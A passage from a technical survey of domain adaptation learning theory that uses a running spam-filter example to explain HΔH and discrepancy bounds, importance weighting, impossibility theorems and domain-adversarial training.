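The threshold of 3,130 examples comes from a simplified formula that leaves out the constants and logarithm of the full theorem. Including them, with the same A, raises the threshold to about 340,000 or more. At 3,130 examples, the simplified bound allows an excess error of 2 × 0.715 = 1.43. The rule therefore compares two vacuous bounds, and any support for it has to come from experiments.

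### Product reviews

Both papers tested the rule on Amazon reviews, using the text to classify each review as positive (four or five stars) or negative (one or two). Clothing was the target, and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods were the sources. In the 2010 version, each product type had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. The features were the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, so linear classifiers have VC dimension d = 1,601.

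Ben-David and colleagues say that they had far too little data for the theorem to give meaningful numbers. Instead, they plotted a simplified bound against α, next to the test error of classifiers trained with the same α. The simplified bound ignores λ because, they argue, one classifier with positive weights on words of praise and negative weights on words of complaint should work for all products. It replaces the HΔH-divergence with the result of a trained discriminator. It also leaves out the estimation term of the divergence because the unlabelled sample "is large", although the term as printed equals 9.7 at that sample size.

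The simplified bound and the test error were both roughly convex in α, and the α that minimised the bound also gave a low test error. In the 2007 paper, the estimated distances from clothing, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen goods, and test error was higher for the more distant sources. More target data lowered the error and raised the best α. With 2,500 target reviews, adding more DVD reviews helped little.

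Blitzer and colleagues used the same constant, 1,600, for every curve to avoid fitting the curves to the data. Different constants would have let them put each curve's minimum wherever they liked. The evidence is still narrow, with one target, four sources and one kind of classifier. For books and DVDs, the distance alone exceeded one half, so the simplified bound gave no information about the size of the error. The bound did order the sources correctly. The tagging experiment, where λ probably varied between representations, did not give the correct order for all three rows.

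### Several sources

When the training mail comes from several groups of users, the learner can give each group its own weight. The 2010 paper gives two bounds for this case. One uses the average of the divergences between each source and the target, and the other uses the divergence between the weighted mixture of sources and the target.

The second can be much smaller. In the newsletter example, existing users' newsletters and personal messages can be two sources, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 to match their shares in the new user's mail. If H can separate the two kinds of mail, half the divergence from the target is 0.4 for the newsletters and 0.6 for the personal messages, a weighted average of 0.48. For the mixture it is 0, because the weighted source mail has the same composition as the target mail, so the penalty of 0.55 that made the bound vacuous disappears.

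Reweighting reduces precision. Newsletters are 5% of the labelled mail but carry 60% of the weight, which has the same effect on the noise term as dividing the sample size by 0.6²/0.05 + 0.4²/0.95, or about 7.4. The 10,000 labelled e-mails are then equivalent to about 1,360. The method also requires knowing which groups the mail falls into and how large each group is at the target.

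## Discrepancy distance and importance weights, 2009 to 2010

In 2009 researchers extended the divergence in the HΔH bound to other kinds of loss and replaced the joint error λ. Importance weighting refines the reweighting of newsletters and personal messages by giving each e-mail its own weight, based on the ratio of the two distributions. In 2010 some of the same researchers published a learning bound for importance weighting that holds even when the weights have no upper limit.

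### A divergence for any loss

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, start from a loss, the cost of predicting one value when the answer is another. For spam labels the cost is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a filter that outputs a probability of spam, it can be the absolute or the squared difference. Write L_S(h, h′) and L_T(h, h′) for the average loss between the predictions of h and h′ on source and target mail. The *discrepancy distance* is

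disc = max |L_T(h, h′) − L_S(h, h′)| over pairs h, h′ in H.

For spam labels this is half the HΔH-divergence, so the penalty in the newsletter example is still 0.55. The discrepancy improves on the divergence in regression, for example with the squared loss and linear functions whose weight vectors have length at most 1. The difference between two such functions is a linear function whose weight vector u has length at most 2, so the discrepancy is the largest value of |E_T[(u·x)²] − E_S[(u·x)²]|. This is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two matrices of second moments, which a computer can find quickly. Two different mailboxes with the same second moments have a discrepancy of 0, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense.

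### Rademacher complexity on the actual sample

To estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled mail, Mansour and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which served above as an intermediate step in chaining. Their version is

R̂ = (2/m) · (average over random signs σ of the largest |Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)| over h in H).

The empirical Rademacher complexity R̂ depends on the e-mails actually collected, whereas the VC dimension describes the worst possible set of e-mails. For functions with values between 0 and 1 and a sample of m e-mails, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average exceeds the sample average by at most R̂ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) for all functions in the class at once.

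Suppose a sample of 10,000 e-mails consists of 100 different messages with 100 copies each, and H can label messages in any way. The VC dimension is infinite, so the VC bound gives no guarantee. However, the random signs on the copies of each message largely cancel, so R̂ is only about 0.09, and the bound on the gap is 13 percentage points at δ = 0.05. For linear functions with weight vectors and inputs of length at most 1, R̂ is at most 2/√m, regardless of the number of words.

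The advantage can disappear on an ordinary sample. For thresholds on a spam score, the sums of signs form a random walk, and R̂ is about 2.5/√m, or 0.025 with 10,000 e-mails. Mansour and colleagues bound the error in estimating the discrepancy between two such samples by 4(R̂_S + R̂_T) plus two confidence terms, for a total of 0.29. They note that the 4 can be replaced by 2, which gives 0.19. The sharper form of the previous section's VC term gives 0.10.

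For the loss |y − y′|^q, they replace the 4 with 4q. Their corollary allows losses up to any bound M, but its proof uses the slope of x^q between 0 and 1, so the factor 4q is right only when predictions differ by at most 1.

### Comparing the best filters instead of using λ

Let h_S* be the filter with the lowest source error and h_T* the one with the lowest target error. In the notation of the previous section, the 2009 bound for spam labels is

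R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T*) + R_S(h, h_S*) + disc + R_S(h_S*, h_T*).

To prove the theorem, we first use the triangle inequality to get R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T*) + R_T(h, h_T*). Replacing R_T(h, h_T*) with R_S(h, h_T*) adds at most disc, and a second triangle inequality bounds R_S(h, h_T*) by R_S(h, h_S*) + R_S(h_S*, h_T*). The printed proof applies these steps in a different order and ends with the disagreement between h_S* and h_T* on the target, while the theorem has it on the source, but both versions are true.

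This bound can be three times smaller than the HΔH bound. Suppose the two mailboxes have the same mail, 10% of it is image spam that no filter in H can read, and one filter gets everything else right. That filter has the lowest error in H on both mailboxes, so the 2009 bound on its error is 10%, which is its true error. Since λ is 20%, the HΔH bound is 30%.

Mansour and colleagues say the two bounds are incomparable in general, but they don't work through a case in which the HΔH bound is smaller. It is smaller in the following example. Suppose four newsletters make up 9%, 11%, 11% and 9% of the mail in both mailboxes. Existing users want only the first blocked, and the new user wants the first three blocked. Filter A blocks none of them, B blocks the first two and C blocks all four. All three filters classify the remaining mail correctly.

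| Filter | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 31% | 40% |
| B | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| C | 31% | 9% | 40% |

Selecting on the source data gives A. The HΔH bound for A is exact, at 9 + 0 + 22 = 31%. The 2009 bound is 9 + 0 + 0 + 40 = 49%, because it uses only A and C, which disagree on all four newsletters.

Mohri's course slides *Domain Adaptation* strengthen the bound by replacing h_S* and h_T* with any two filters in H and measuring their disagreement on the source or target distribution, whichever makes it smaller. The slides compare the new bound with the HΔH bound in two special cases, but it is never larger than the HΔH bound in any case. If both filters are the h* that achieves λ, the new bound becomes R_S(h, h*) + disc + R_T(h*), and R_S(h, h*) is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

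The bound still cannot be computed from source labels, because the lowest target error and h_T* are as unknown as λ. The term R_S(h, h_S*) measures how often h and h_S* disagree on the source, which can be more than the excess error of h. For example, two filters that are each wrong on 10% of the source mail can disagree on 20% of it.

The proof requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, which the squared loss doesn't. For the squared loss, Mansour and colleagues compare the functions that the same kernel method would learn from the source sample and from a labelled target sample. If the target's labelling rule belongs to H and agrees with the source's rule on the sample, the losses of the two functions differ at every input by at most a constant times √(disc/ρ), where ρ is the regularisation strength.

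This result suggests weighting the source e-mails to minimise the discrepancy. For spam labels, finding these weights is a linear program with one constraint for each set of e-mails on which two filters can disagree. With d = 10 and 20,000 e-mails, the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows up to about 10⁷⁴ such sets. If the filters are thresholds on a score, sorting the e-mails by score is enough to find the weights. Each source e-mail's weight is the share of target e-mails that lie between it and the next source e-mail, and the largest share is the remaining discrepancy.

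### Weighting by the density ratio

Let p_S and p_T be the densities of source and target mail, and give each source e-mail the *importance weight* w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). Under covariate shift the weighted average loss is right on average:

E_S[w(x)·loss(x)] = ∫ (p_T(x)/p_S(x))·loss(x)·p_S(x) dx = ∫ loss(x)·p_T(x) dx = target error.

Newsletters rise from 5% to 60% of the mail, so they get weight 12, and personal messages get weight 0.42. The filter's weighted source error is 0.05·12·0.20 + 0.95·0.42·0.01 = 12.4%, which equals its target error.

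The price is variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, express it with the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. For order α it is

D_α = (1/(α − 1))·log₂ E_T[w^(α−1)].

The quantity d₂ = 2^D₂ is the average weight under the target, which equals the second moment of the weight under the source, E_S[w²]. It is 1 when the distributions agree. In the newsletter example it is 7.4, the factor by which weighting the two groups reduced the effective sample size.

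If no weight exceeds M, Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed filter gives a gap of at most M·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With M = 12, 10,000 e-mails and δ = 0.05, this is 16 points. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, replaces it with

2M·ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2d₂·ln(1/δ)/m),

or 6.9 points. Cortes and colleagues also give a lower limit. If H contains a filter that is always wrong and M is not too large for the sample, then with at least some fixed probability a filter in H has a gap of √((d₂ − 1)/(4m)) or more, which is 1.3 points here.

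### Two Gaussians

Often the weights have no finite upper bound M. Suppose spam scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the source, and mean μ and standard deviation σ at the target. If σ = 1 and μ = 0.05, the weight at score x is exp(0.05x − 0.00125), which grows without limit as x increases. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, uses this pair to show how restrictive it is to assume bounded weights. The two distributions are nearly the same, and the weight doesn't reach 2 until a score of about 14, which practically never occurs.

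The second moment is the integral of p_T²/p_S. For large scores the logarithm of this ratio behaves like −x²/σ² + x²/2, so the integral is finite exactly when σ² < 2. In that case

d₂ = exp(μ²/(2 − σ²)) / √(σ²(2 − σ²)).

| μ | σ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 1.5 | infinite |

In general, the source's standard deviation must be more than 1/√2, or about 0.71, times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios of 0.75 and 0.3 with two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians. Weighted ERM learned well at 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

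With μ = 0 and σ = 10, a source e-mail with a score of 0 has weight 0.1, and one with a score of 4 has weight 275. The choice of filter then depends on a few e-mails with extreme scores. Even these don't represent most of the target mail, because about 65% of it has scores beyond 4.5 in either direction, and a sample of 10,000 source e-mails rarely includes any that extreme.

### The bound for unbounded weights

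Cortes and colleagues need only a finite d₂. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

target error ≤ weighted source error + 2^(5/4)·√d₂·( (p ln(2em/p) + ln(4/δ)) / m )^(3/8).

Here p is the *pseudo-dimension* of the losses, the VC dimension of the sets of pairs (x, t) for which the loss at x exceeds t. For spam labels with a fixed labelling rule, p equals d. Multiplying the losses by positive weights doesn't change p, because the thresholds t can be multiplied by the same weights.

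Write E for the fraction in brackets. The exponent 3/8 comes from three steps.

1. The expected loss is the integral over t of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Exceeding t is a yes-or-no event, so the relative-deviation bound limits the gap in its probability to ε times the square root of that probability, with ε = 2√E.
2. A finite second moment is not quite enough to make the integral of this square root converge. The proof cuts it off at a large t and pays a logarithmic factor, so the gap is at most √d₂·ε·√(2 + ln(1/ε)).
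3. To get a simple formula, Cortes and colleagues use ε·√(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) ≤ ε^(3/4), which is the inequality 1 + u ≤ eᵘ in disguise. The gap is then at most √2·(2√E)^(3/4)·√d₂, which is the theorem, with the constant 2^(5/4) as stated.

The true rate in m is therefore 1/√m up to logarithms, and the exponent 3/8 comes from simplifying the bound. Shalizi points out that 3/4 is the best power that works for every ε up to 1. A better power fails only for ε near 1, where the bound is useless anyway.

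Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013) repaired step 2 in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, after finding earlier proofs of such bounds, including Vapnik's, to be incorrect or incomplete. One gap was an unproved claim that a binomial variable reaches its mean with probability above 1/4. The constant-1 VC bound also uses this claim, which Greenberg and Mohri proved that year. The new proof replaces √(2 + ln(1/ε)) with ½ + √(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The new expression is smaller when ε is below 0.4, so the 2010 bound still follows wherever it limits the gap to less than about 0.71.

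They also proved that the exponent is exactly 1/2 if a moment of order α above 2 is finite, although the constant grows without limit as α approaches 2. For Gaussians with σ > 1, the moment of order α is finite only if α < σ²/(σ² − 1), a condition that *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives in another setting. If the second moment is finite, then σ² < 2 and some moment of order above 2 is also finite, so for Gaussians a finite second moment always gives the rate 1/√m.

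The next table uses μ = 0 and σ = 1.2, where the third moment is finite and the fourth is not. The class flags up to five intervals of scores, so p = 10, and δ is 0.05.

| Bound | Gap at m = 10,000 | m for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second moment, exponent 3/8 (2010) | 0.43 | 719,000 |
| Second moment, logarithm kept (2013) | 0.37 | 239,000 |
| Third moment, exponent 1/2 (2013) | 0.31 | 126,000 |
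| No shift, constant-1 VC bound | 0.095 | 8,900 |

Since d₂ is only 1.11, the shift accounts for little of the difference from the last row. Most of it arises because the proof has to allow for unbounded losses. In the newsletter example, where d₂ is 7.4, the 2010 bound is vacuous at 10,000 e-mails.

### Where the source has no data

If the source never produces some kind of e-mail, the ratio for it has a zero denominator. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) lists as a standard assumption of weighting that the target's support lies inside the source's. Suppose 30% of the new user's mail is in a language that existing users never receive. The weighted average then converges to the part of the target error that comes from the other 70%, and the true error can be up to 30 percentage points higher. The average weight converges to 0.7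 instead of 1, which would reveal the problem if the weights were known exactly.

The discrepancy has a similar lower bound. If two filters can disagree on exactly the mail in the new language, the discrepancy is at least 0.3, and Mansour and colleagues show that reweighting cannot bring it below that.

A gap in support affects the discrepancy only if filters in H can disagree there. If source scores always end in an odd digit and target scores always end in an even one, every source e-mail has weight 0. Every filter then has a weighted error of 0, so importance weighting fails completely. But if the scores are evenly spread, the discrepancy for threshold filters is only 0.002.

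### Estimated, clipped and corrected weights

Cortes and colleagues assume that the exact weights are known. Shalizi notes that estimating them is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard in high dimensions. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) reports that much of the theory still assumes a density ratio that is bounded or known exactly, and sets out to estimate unbounded ratios.

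A common remedy is to clip the weights at some level B. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) fits the clipped ratio directly. The sample size it needs depends on B and on the Rademacher complexity of the clipped class of ratios, and more clipping never raises that complexity. In the Gaussian example with σ = 1.2, clipping at 5 changes the weighted error of any filter by at most 0.12 points on average. In the newsletter example, clipping at 6 can leave 30 points of error uncounted. Cortes and colleagues found that capping the largest 1% of the weights made their results worse, but replacing each weight with the average weight in its quantile made weighted learning converge faster.

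Weighting is sometimes unnecessary. If no weight exceeds M, a function's mean squared distance from the truth is at most M times as large on the target as on the source, so low error on the source implies low error on the target. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) uses this to show that unweighted kernel regression is optimal when the weights are bounded. If only the weights' second moment is bounded, the unweighted method still converges, but more slowly than the best possible rate, which weighting restores up to logarithmic factors.

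*Doubly robust* methods reduce the effect of errors in the weights by adding a rough pilot model of the labels. The weighted source data then serve only to correct the pilot, so the leading error is a product of the errors in the weights and the pilot. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses these methods for regression.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the ratio after a learned function compresses the input to a few dimensions. This would solve the odd-and-even problem if the function dropped the last digit. The paper has to assume its rates for estimating the ratio in the learned space, because the ratio can be smooth under the ideal function but not under the learned one.

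*Regularized Transport Weights* (2026) uses the discrepancy to choose both the weights and the target points to label. Its version of the discrepancy compares differences in loss between pairs of hypotheses, so mail that every filter gets equally wrong adds nothing to it.

The HΔH bound needs source labels and unlabelled mail from both sides, plus the hope that λ is small. The alternatives need other things.

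| Approach | What it needs that the HΔH bound does not |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy bound | The lowest target error and the disagreement between the two best filters, in place of λ |
| Importance weighting | The exact density ratio, with a finite second moment, and one labelling rule for both sides |
| Clipped weights | A clipping level and a class of candidate ratios with bounded complexity |
| Doubly robust regression | An estimated ratio and a pilot model of the labels |
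| Latent-space weights | A representation that keeps everything relevant to the label |
| *Regularized Transport Weights* | Labels for some target points |

Density ratios cannot correct a change in the labelling rule. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study a learner that has labelled data from both the source and the target and gives the source a total weight u. At each input, each distribution has a score whose sign shows which label it favours and whose size depends on how common the input is and how one-sided its labels are. If the target's score is 0.2 and the source's is −0.3, the mixture's score is 0.2 − 0.5u, so the learner is trained towards the wrong label at that input once u exceeds 0.4. Chen and Feng calculate exactly how much target error a given error on the mixture allows. This amount depends on both distributions and changes with u, whereas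 the discrepancy is a single number for each pair of distributions.

They also construct a class of problems in which the source labels are systematically reversed, so flipping them gives an accurate target rule. If there are at least twice as many source examples as target examples, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel that keeps the original labels can do exponentially worse in the worst case, whatever non-negative weights it uses. All such weightings return the wrong answer when every label in both samples happens to be wrong for the target.

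## Proofs that unlabelled data cannot guarantee transfer, 2010 to 2026

A provider with unlimited unlabelled mail from both the source and the new user still cannot evaluate the HΔH bound, because the joint error λ depends on how the new user would label that mail. With enough of those labels, the provider could train on them and would hardly need the bound. From 2010 onwards, a series of proofs showed that the same obstacle prevents every method that sees only source labels from guaranteeing transfer. One popular way of training neural networks nevertheless minimises the bound's two measurable terms and leaves out λ.

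### Two users with the same mail

Suppose again that spam scores have three decimals. Existing users' scores all end in an odd digit, the new user's scores all end in an even digit, and both sets are evenly spread. All the existing mail is legitimate. The new user could be A, who considers all the new mail legitimate, or B, who considers all of it spam.

The provider receives the same labelled source mail and unlabelled target mail in both cases. No score occurs in both mailboxes, so neither A nor B contradicts an existing label, and covariate shift holds for both. As with the interval filters in the first section, every filter misclassifies at least half of the target mail in at least one of the two cases.

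For threshold filters, half the HΔH-divergence is 0.002. The joint error λ is 0 for user A, because the filter that flags nothing is right everywhere. It is 1 for user B, because a threshold treats odd and even scores almost alike, and whatever it gets right in one mailbox it gets wrong in the other. The bound for the filter that flags nothing is 0.2% for A and 100.2% for B. Both values are correct, but the data do not show which one applies. Any estimate of λ from these data is off by at least one half for one of the two users, so no method has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing one half.

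Enlarging H does not solve the problem. If H also contains a filter that flags even last digits, λ falls to 0 for both users, but half the divergence rises to 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

A provider with some target labels can get an upper limit on λ by adding one filter's error on them to its source error. But this already measures the filter's target error, which the bound was meant to limit. Finding λ itself requires comparing all the filters in H on target mail, and by uniform convergence a sample large enough for that is also large enough for ERM on the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a consistent estimator of λ by Redko and colleagues, which treats the best joint filter as a kind of average of the two labelling rules and also requires target labels.

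### Which assumptions are not enough

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether dependence on the divergence and λ might be a weakness of plain ERM that a better learner could avoid. They let the learner use the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample in any way, and considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ.

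Their odd-and-even construction shows that covariate shift and a small divergence together do not guarantee transfer. The result applies to every learner because a learner's filter depends only on the two samples, which look the same for A and B. The filter's errors for the two users add up to 1, so each possible pair of samples gives an error of at least one half for A or for B. One of the two users therefore has such an error with probability at least one half. This holds for all sample sizes m and m′, and for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible messages.

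A second construction keeps λ small and makes the divergence large. Suppose existing users' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, mail between 0.85 and 0.95 is spam, and all other mail is legitimate. The new user's scores are all above 0.95. The odd-and-even trick again separates the two mailboxes in that range, so the new user can be A or B without violating covariate shift.

For user A, the filter that flags nothing has a target error of 0 and a source error of 10%, so λ is 10%. For user B, the filter that flags everything above 0.85 has a target error of 0 and a source error of 5%, so λ is 5%. Shrinking the three intervals makes λ as small as we like, but the learner still cannot tell A from B. Half the divergence is 0.95.

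| Assumptions that hold | Enough for transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No | λ can be 0 or 1 for the same data |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No | The new mail can lie where no source label constrains it |
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes | The 2010 bound limits the target error |

None of the three assumptions is enough by itself to guarantee transfer, since each belongs to a pair that is not enough. The pair that is enough does not need covariate shift, which most work on the subject assumes.

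The second construction is also a problem for the weighting methods of the previous section. ERM on the source picks the filter that flags everything scoring above 0.85, which is wrong on all of A's mail and right on all of B's. Weighting the source mail to match the new user's puts all the weight on scores above 0.95, where the source mail is labelled legitimate. The weighted method therefore passes everything, which is right on all of A's mail and wrong on all of B's. Whether weighting helps depends on the user, even though the training data is identical for both.

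Two mailboxes with no scores in common are artificial. Ben-David and colleagues answer that one can give every missing score a very small probability and leave the examples otherwise unchanged. The learner would then eventually see the missing labels, but only with an enormous sample, whose size depends on how much the two mailboxes overlap.

### Full overlap and the birthday problem

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) found that the learner needs far too much data even when the source and target distributions overlap generously. Urner's doctoral thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013), gives a full proof.

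Suppose there are N possible messages, all equally likely in existing users' mail, and an arbitrary half of them are spam. The new user receives either only the spam half or only the legitimate half, with each message in that half equally likely. H contains two filters, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. One of them makes no errors on the new user's mail. No importance weight exceeds 2, the HΔH-divergence is 0 and covariate shift holds. A single labelled e-mail from the new user would show which filter is correct.

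Without that label, the learner has to find a message that occurs in both samples. A message that occurs in only one says nothing about the other, because the division into halves is arbitrary. This is the birthday problem, in which a group needs only about √N people before two of them share one of N birthdays. To reach a target error of ε with failure probability δ, where ε + δ is at least 1/4 but below 1/2, the two samples must together contain at least about

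√( N·ln(1/(2(ε + δ))) )

e-mails. For smaller ε + δ, Urner's theorem has √(N ln 2). With a trillion possible messages and ε + δ = 1/4, this is about 830,000 e-mails. If a message is a combination of 100 words that may or may not occur, N is 2¹⁰⁰ and the learner needs about 9·10¹⁴.

The joint error λ is 1/2 in this example because each filter is wrong on half of the source mail, so the result agrees with the 2010 theorems. It also shows that bounding the weights doesn't make up for a large λ unless the number of samples grows with the number of possible messages.

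If the provider knew the density ratio, which is 2 on one half of the messages and 0 on the other, one source e-mail with a positive weight would be enough. Urner concludes that learning this ratio from samples must be as hard as the problem itself. Urner also proves that a coarser quantity can be estimated from unlabelled samples whose size doesn't depend on N. This quantity is the smallest ratio of source to target probability over a collection of sets with finite VC dimension and a minimum target probability. For rectangles in two features, with each probability accurate to 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 9.4 million e-mails from each mailbox.

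### Where source labels are enough

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that the hardness result has often been misread, because it covers only a subclass of adaptation problems and has no implications for problems that are easy to learn without shift. This is correct, since the source labels in the birthday construction divide the messages arbitrarily, so no small class fits them even on the source distribution.

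Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, made the same distinction. Suppose the learner knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains a filter with zero source error, and no importance weight exceeds M. The target error is then at most M times the source error, so ERM can make both as small as we like with enough source data and no target data. In the newsletter example, M is 12 and the source error is 1.95%, so this bound is 23%, compared with a true target error of 12.4% and an HΔH bound above 57%. The bound is not useful when the source error cannot approach zero. If the source error is at least 10% and M is 12, the bound is at least 120%.

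Knowing a class that is perfect for the *target* helps much less, as the birthday construction shows. The learner then also needs smoothness, meaning that similar e-mails usually have the same label. Suppose n features lie between 0 and 1 and e-mails with opposite labels are at least 1/L apart. Ben-David reports a guarantee for the method that gives each new e-mail the label of its nearest neighbour in the source sample. If every box in feature space has at least a share C of its target probability at the source, the expected target error is at most

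(4L√n/C)·m^(−1/(n+1)).

With two features, L = 5 and C = 1/2, an expected error of 10% requires about 180 million labelled source e-mails. The method needs no target data, but the exponent makes the requirement grow quickly with n. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because Ben-David and Urner's lower bound also applies to smooth rules, with (L + 1)ⁿ in place of N. For 20 features and L = 5, that bound is about 50 million e-mails.

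Unlabelled target mail can replace much of the labelled mail. Ben-David and Urner divide the feature space into small boxes, throw out every source e-mail whose box contains no target e-mail, and run ERM on the rest. If both the labelling rule and some filter in H keep a margin γ on the new user's mail, the labelled sample has to grow only with the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning. The unlabelled sample grows with the number of boxes. For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* quotes it asks for about 43,000 unlabelled e-mails with two features and 9·10¹⁷ with ten. (The survey prints δ as a factor inside the logarithm, but the argument needs it as a divisor.)

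Some problems require a little unlabelled mail from the new user. Suppose existing users receive three kinds of e-mail in equal shares, at positions −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and only the middle kind is legitimate. A linear filter can flag either kind of spam alone, but it cannot flag both without also flagging the legitimate mail. The new user receives legitimate mail and one kind of spam, in equal shares. A provider that must deliver a linear filter without seeing the new user's mail has to guess which kind of spam that user receives, and a wrong guess gives an error of at least one half. Ben-David describes a two-stage remedy in which the provider learns any accurate rule from existing users' mail, then labels the new user's mail with that rule and trains the linear filter on it.

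These results concern the worst case within a family of problems. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead assumes a probability distribution over the possible triples of source, target and labelling rule, and measures the average error. It defines a problem's difficulty as the uncertainty (entropy) about the target labels that remains after the learner has seen both samples, and proves that this quantity gives a lower limit on any learner's average error. If users A and B are equally likely, one full bit of uncertainty remains and the best average error is 50%. Assuming instead that nine in ten new users are like A is alone enough to reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits and give a filter that passes everything an average error of 10%.

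### Domain-adversarial training

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin and colleagues (2016) built a training method on the bound. The method uses a three-part network to learn a representation with a low training error and a small divergence, as Ben-David and colleagues proposed in 2006.

- The feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers.
- The label predictor uses these numbers to classify labelled source examples.
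- The domain classifier uses the same numbers to guess whether an example comes from the source or the target. It needs no class labels, so it can train on unlabelled target data.

The domain classifier learns to tell source data from target data, while the extractor learns to help the label predictor and to confuse the domain classifier. To train all three at once, Ganin and colleagues put a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the extractor's output to the domain classifier unchanged. When the network computes how to adjust its weights, the layer multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by a negative constant, so the extractor's weights change in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse. The size of the constant determines how much alignment counts relative to accuracy on the source.

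The label predictor's loss stands in for the source error. The domain classifier's loss stands in for the divergence, by the formula 2·(1 − 2·err) from the A-distance. With m labelled source examples and m unlabelled target examples, Ganin and colleagues justify the method with the bound

target error ≤ empirical source error + √( (4/m)·(d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) ) + empirical H-divergence + 4·√( (1/m)·(d ln(2m/d) + ln(4/δ)) ) + λ.

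For d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the first root is 0.19 and the second term is 0.36, so the bound is vacuous before we add any error, divergence or λ. The second term also has the shortened ln(2m/d), which doesn't follow from the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

A larger problem is that this version returns to the H-divergence of 2006, which brings back the mistake that the HΔH-divergence had corrected. The theorem also assumes a representation fixed in advance. Here the extractor learns from the same examples, so d would have to describe the whole network, not just the label predictor.

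### How alignment can raise the joint error

λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a label predictor can achieve on data transformed by the extractor g, so it changes with g. The method cannot control λ because it has no target labels.

In 2019 Zhao and colleagues gave a counterexample. Suppose existing users' mail has scores spread evenly between −1 and 0, and messages scoring above −0.5 are spam. The new user's mail has scores spread evenly between 1 and 2, and messages scoring below 1.5 are spam. The filter that flags scores between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either mailbox, so λ is 0 for interval filters.

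If the extractor now adds 1 to the existing users' scores and subtracts 1 from the new user's, both sets of scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But spam lies above 0.5 for the existing users and below 0.5 for the new one, so the source and target errors of every filter add up to 1. A filter that is perfect at the source is wrong on all of the new user's mail. The extractor has minimised both measurable terms, but λ has risen from 0 to 1.

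An extractor that replaces the new user's score x with 2 − x aligns the mailboxes equally well and puts spam above 0.5 in both, which gives a target error of 0. The two extractors have the same training objective value, so which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and chance.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that alignment forces errors when the share of spam differs between source and target. Suppose spam makes up 30% of existing users' mail and 60% of the new user's. If the extractor has made the two mailboxes identical, any filter flags the same share p of both. Its source error is at least |p − 0.3| and its target error at least |p − 0.6|, so the two errors sum to at least 30 percentage points. A filter with no source errors is therefore wrong on at least 30% of the new user's mail, even if a perfect filter existed before the alignment.

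Their theorem covers incomplete alignment too. Write J_Y for the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions of source and target, and J_Z for the same distance between the transformed inputs. (The Jensen–Shannon distance is a measure of difference that lies between 0 and 1 and obeys the triangle inequality.) If J_Y is at least J_Z, then

source error + target error ≥ ½·(J_Y − J_Z)².

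The proof goes from the source labels to the filter's predictions at the source, then to its predictions at the target, and then to the target labels. The predictions can differ by at most J_Z between source and target because they depend only on the transformed inputs. The distance between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error. For shares of 30% and 60% with complete alignment, the theorem gives only 3.3 points, while the direct count above gives 30, so the harm can be far greater than the theorem's figure.

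An extractor can also discard information needed to classify the new user's mail. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), by Johansson and colleagues, studies this problem under covariate shift. For example, suppose an e-mail is spam exactly when its sender is on a blocklist. Half of existing users' e-mails come from blocklisted senders, and those e-mails, and no others, contain a link. Half of the new user's e-mails also come from blocklisted senders and half contain a link, but the two properties are independent.

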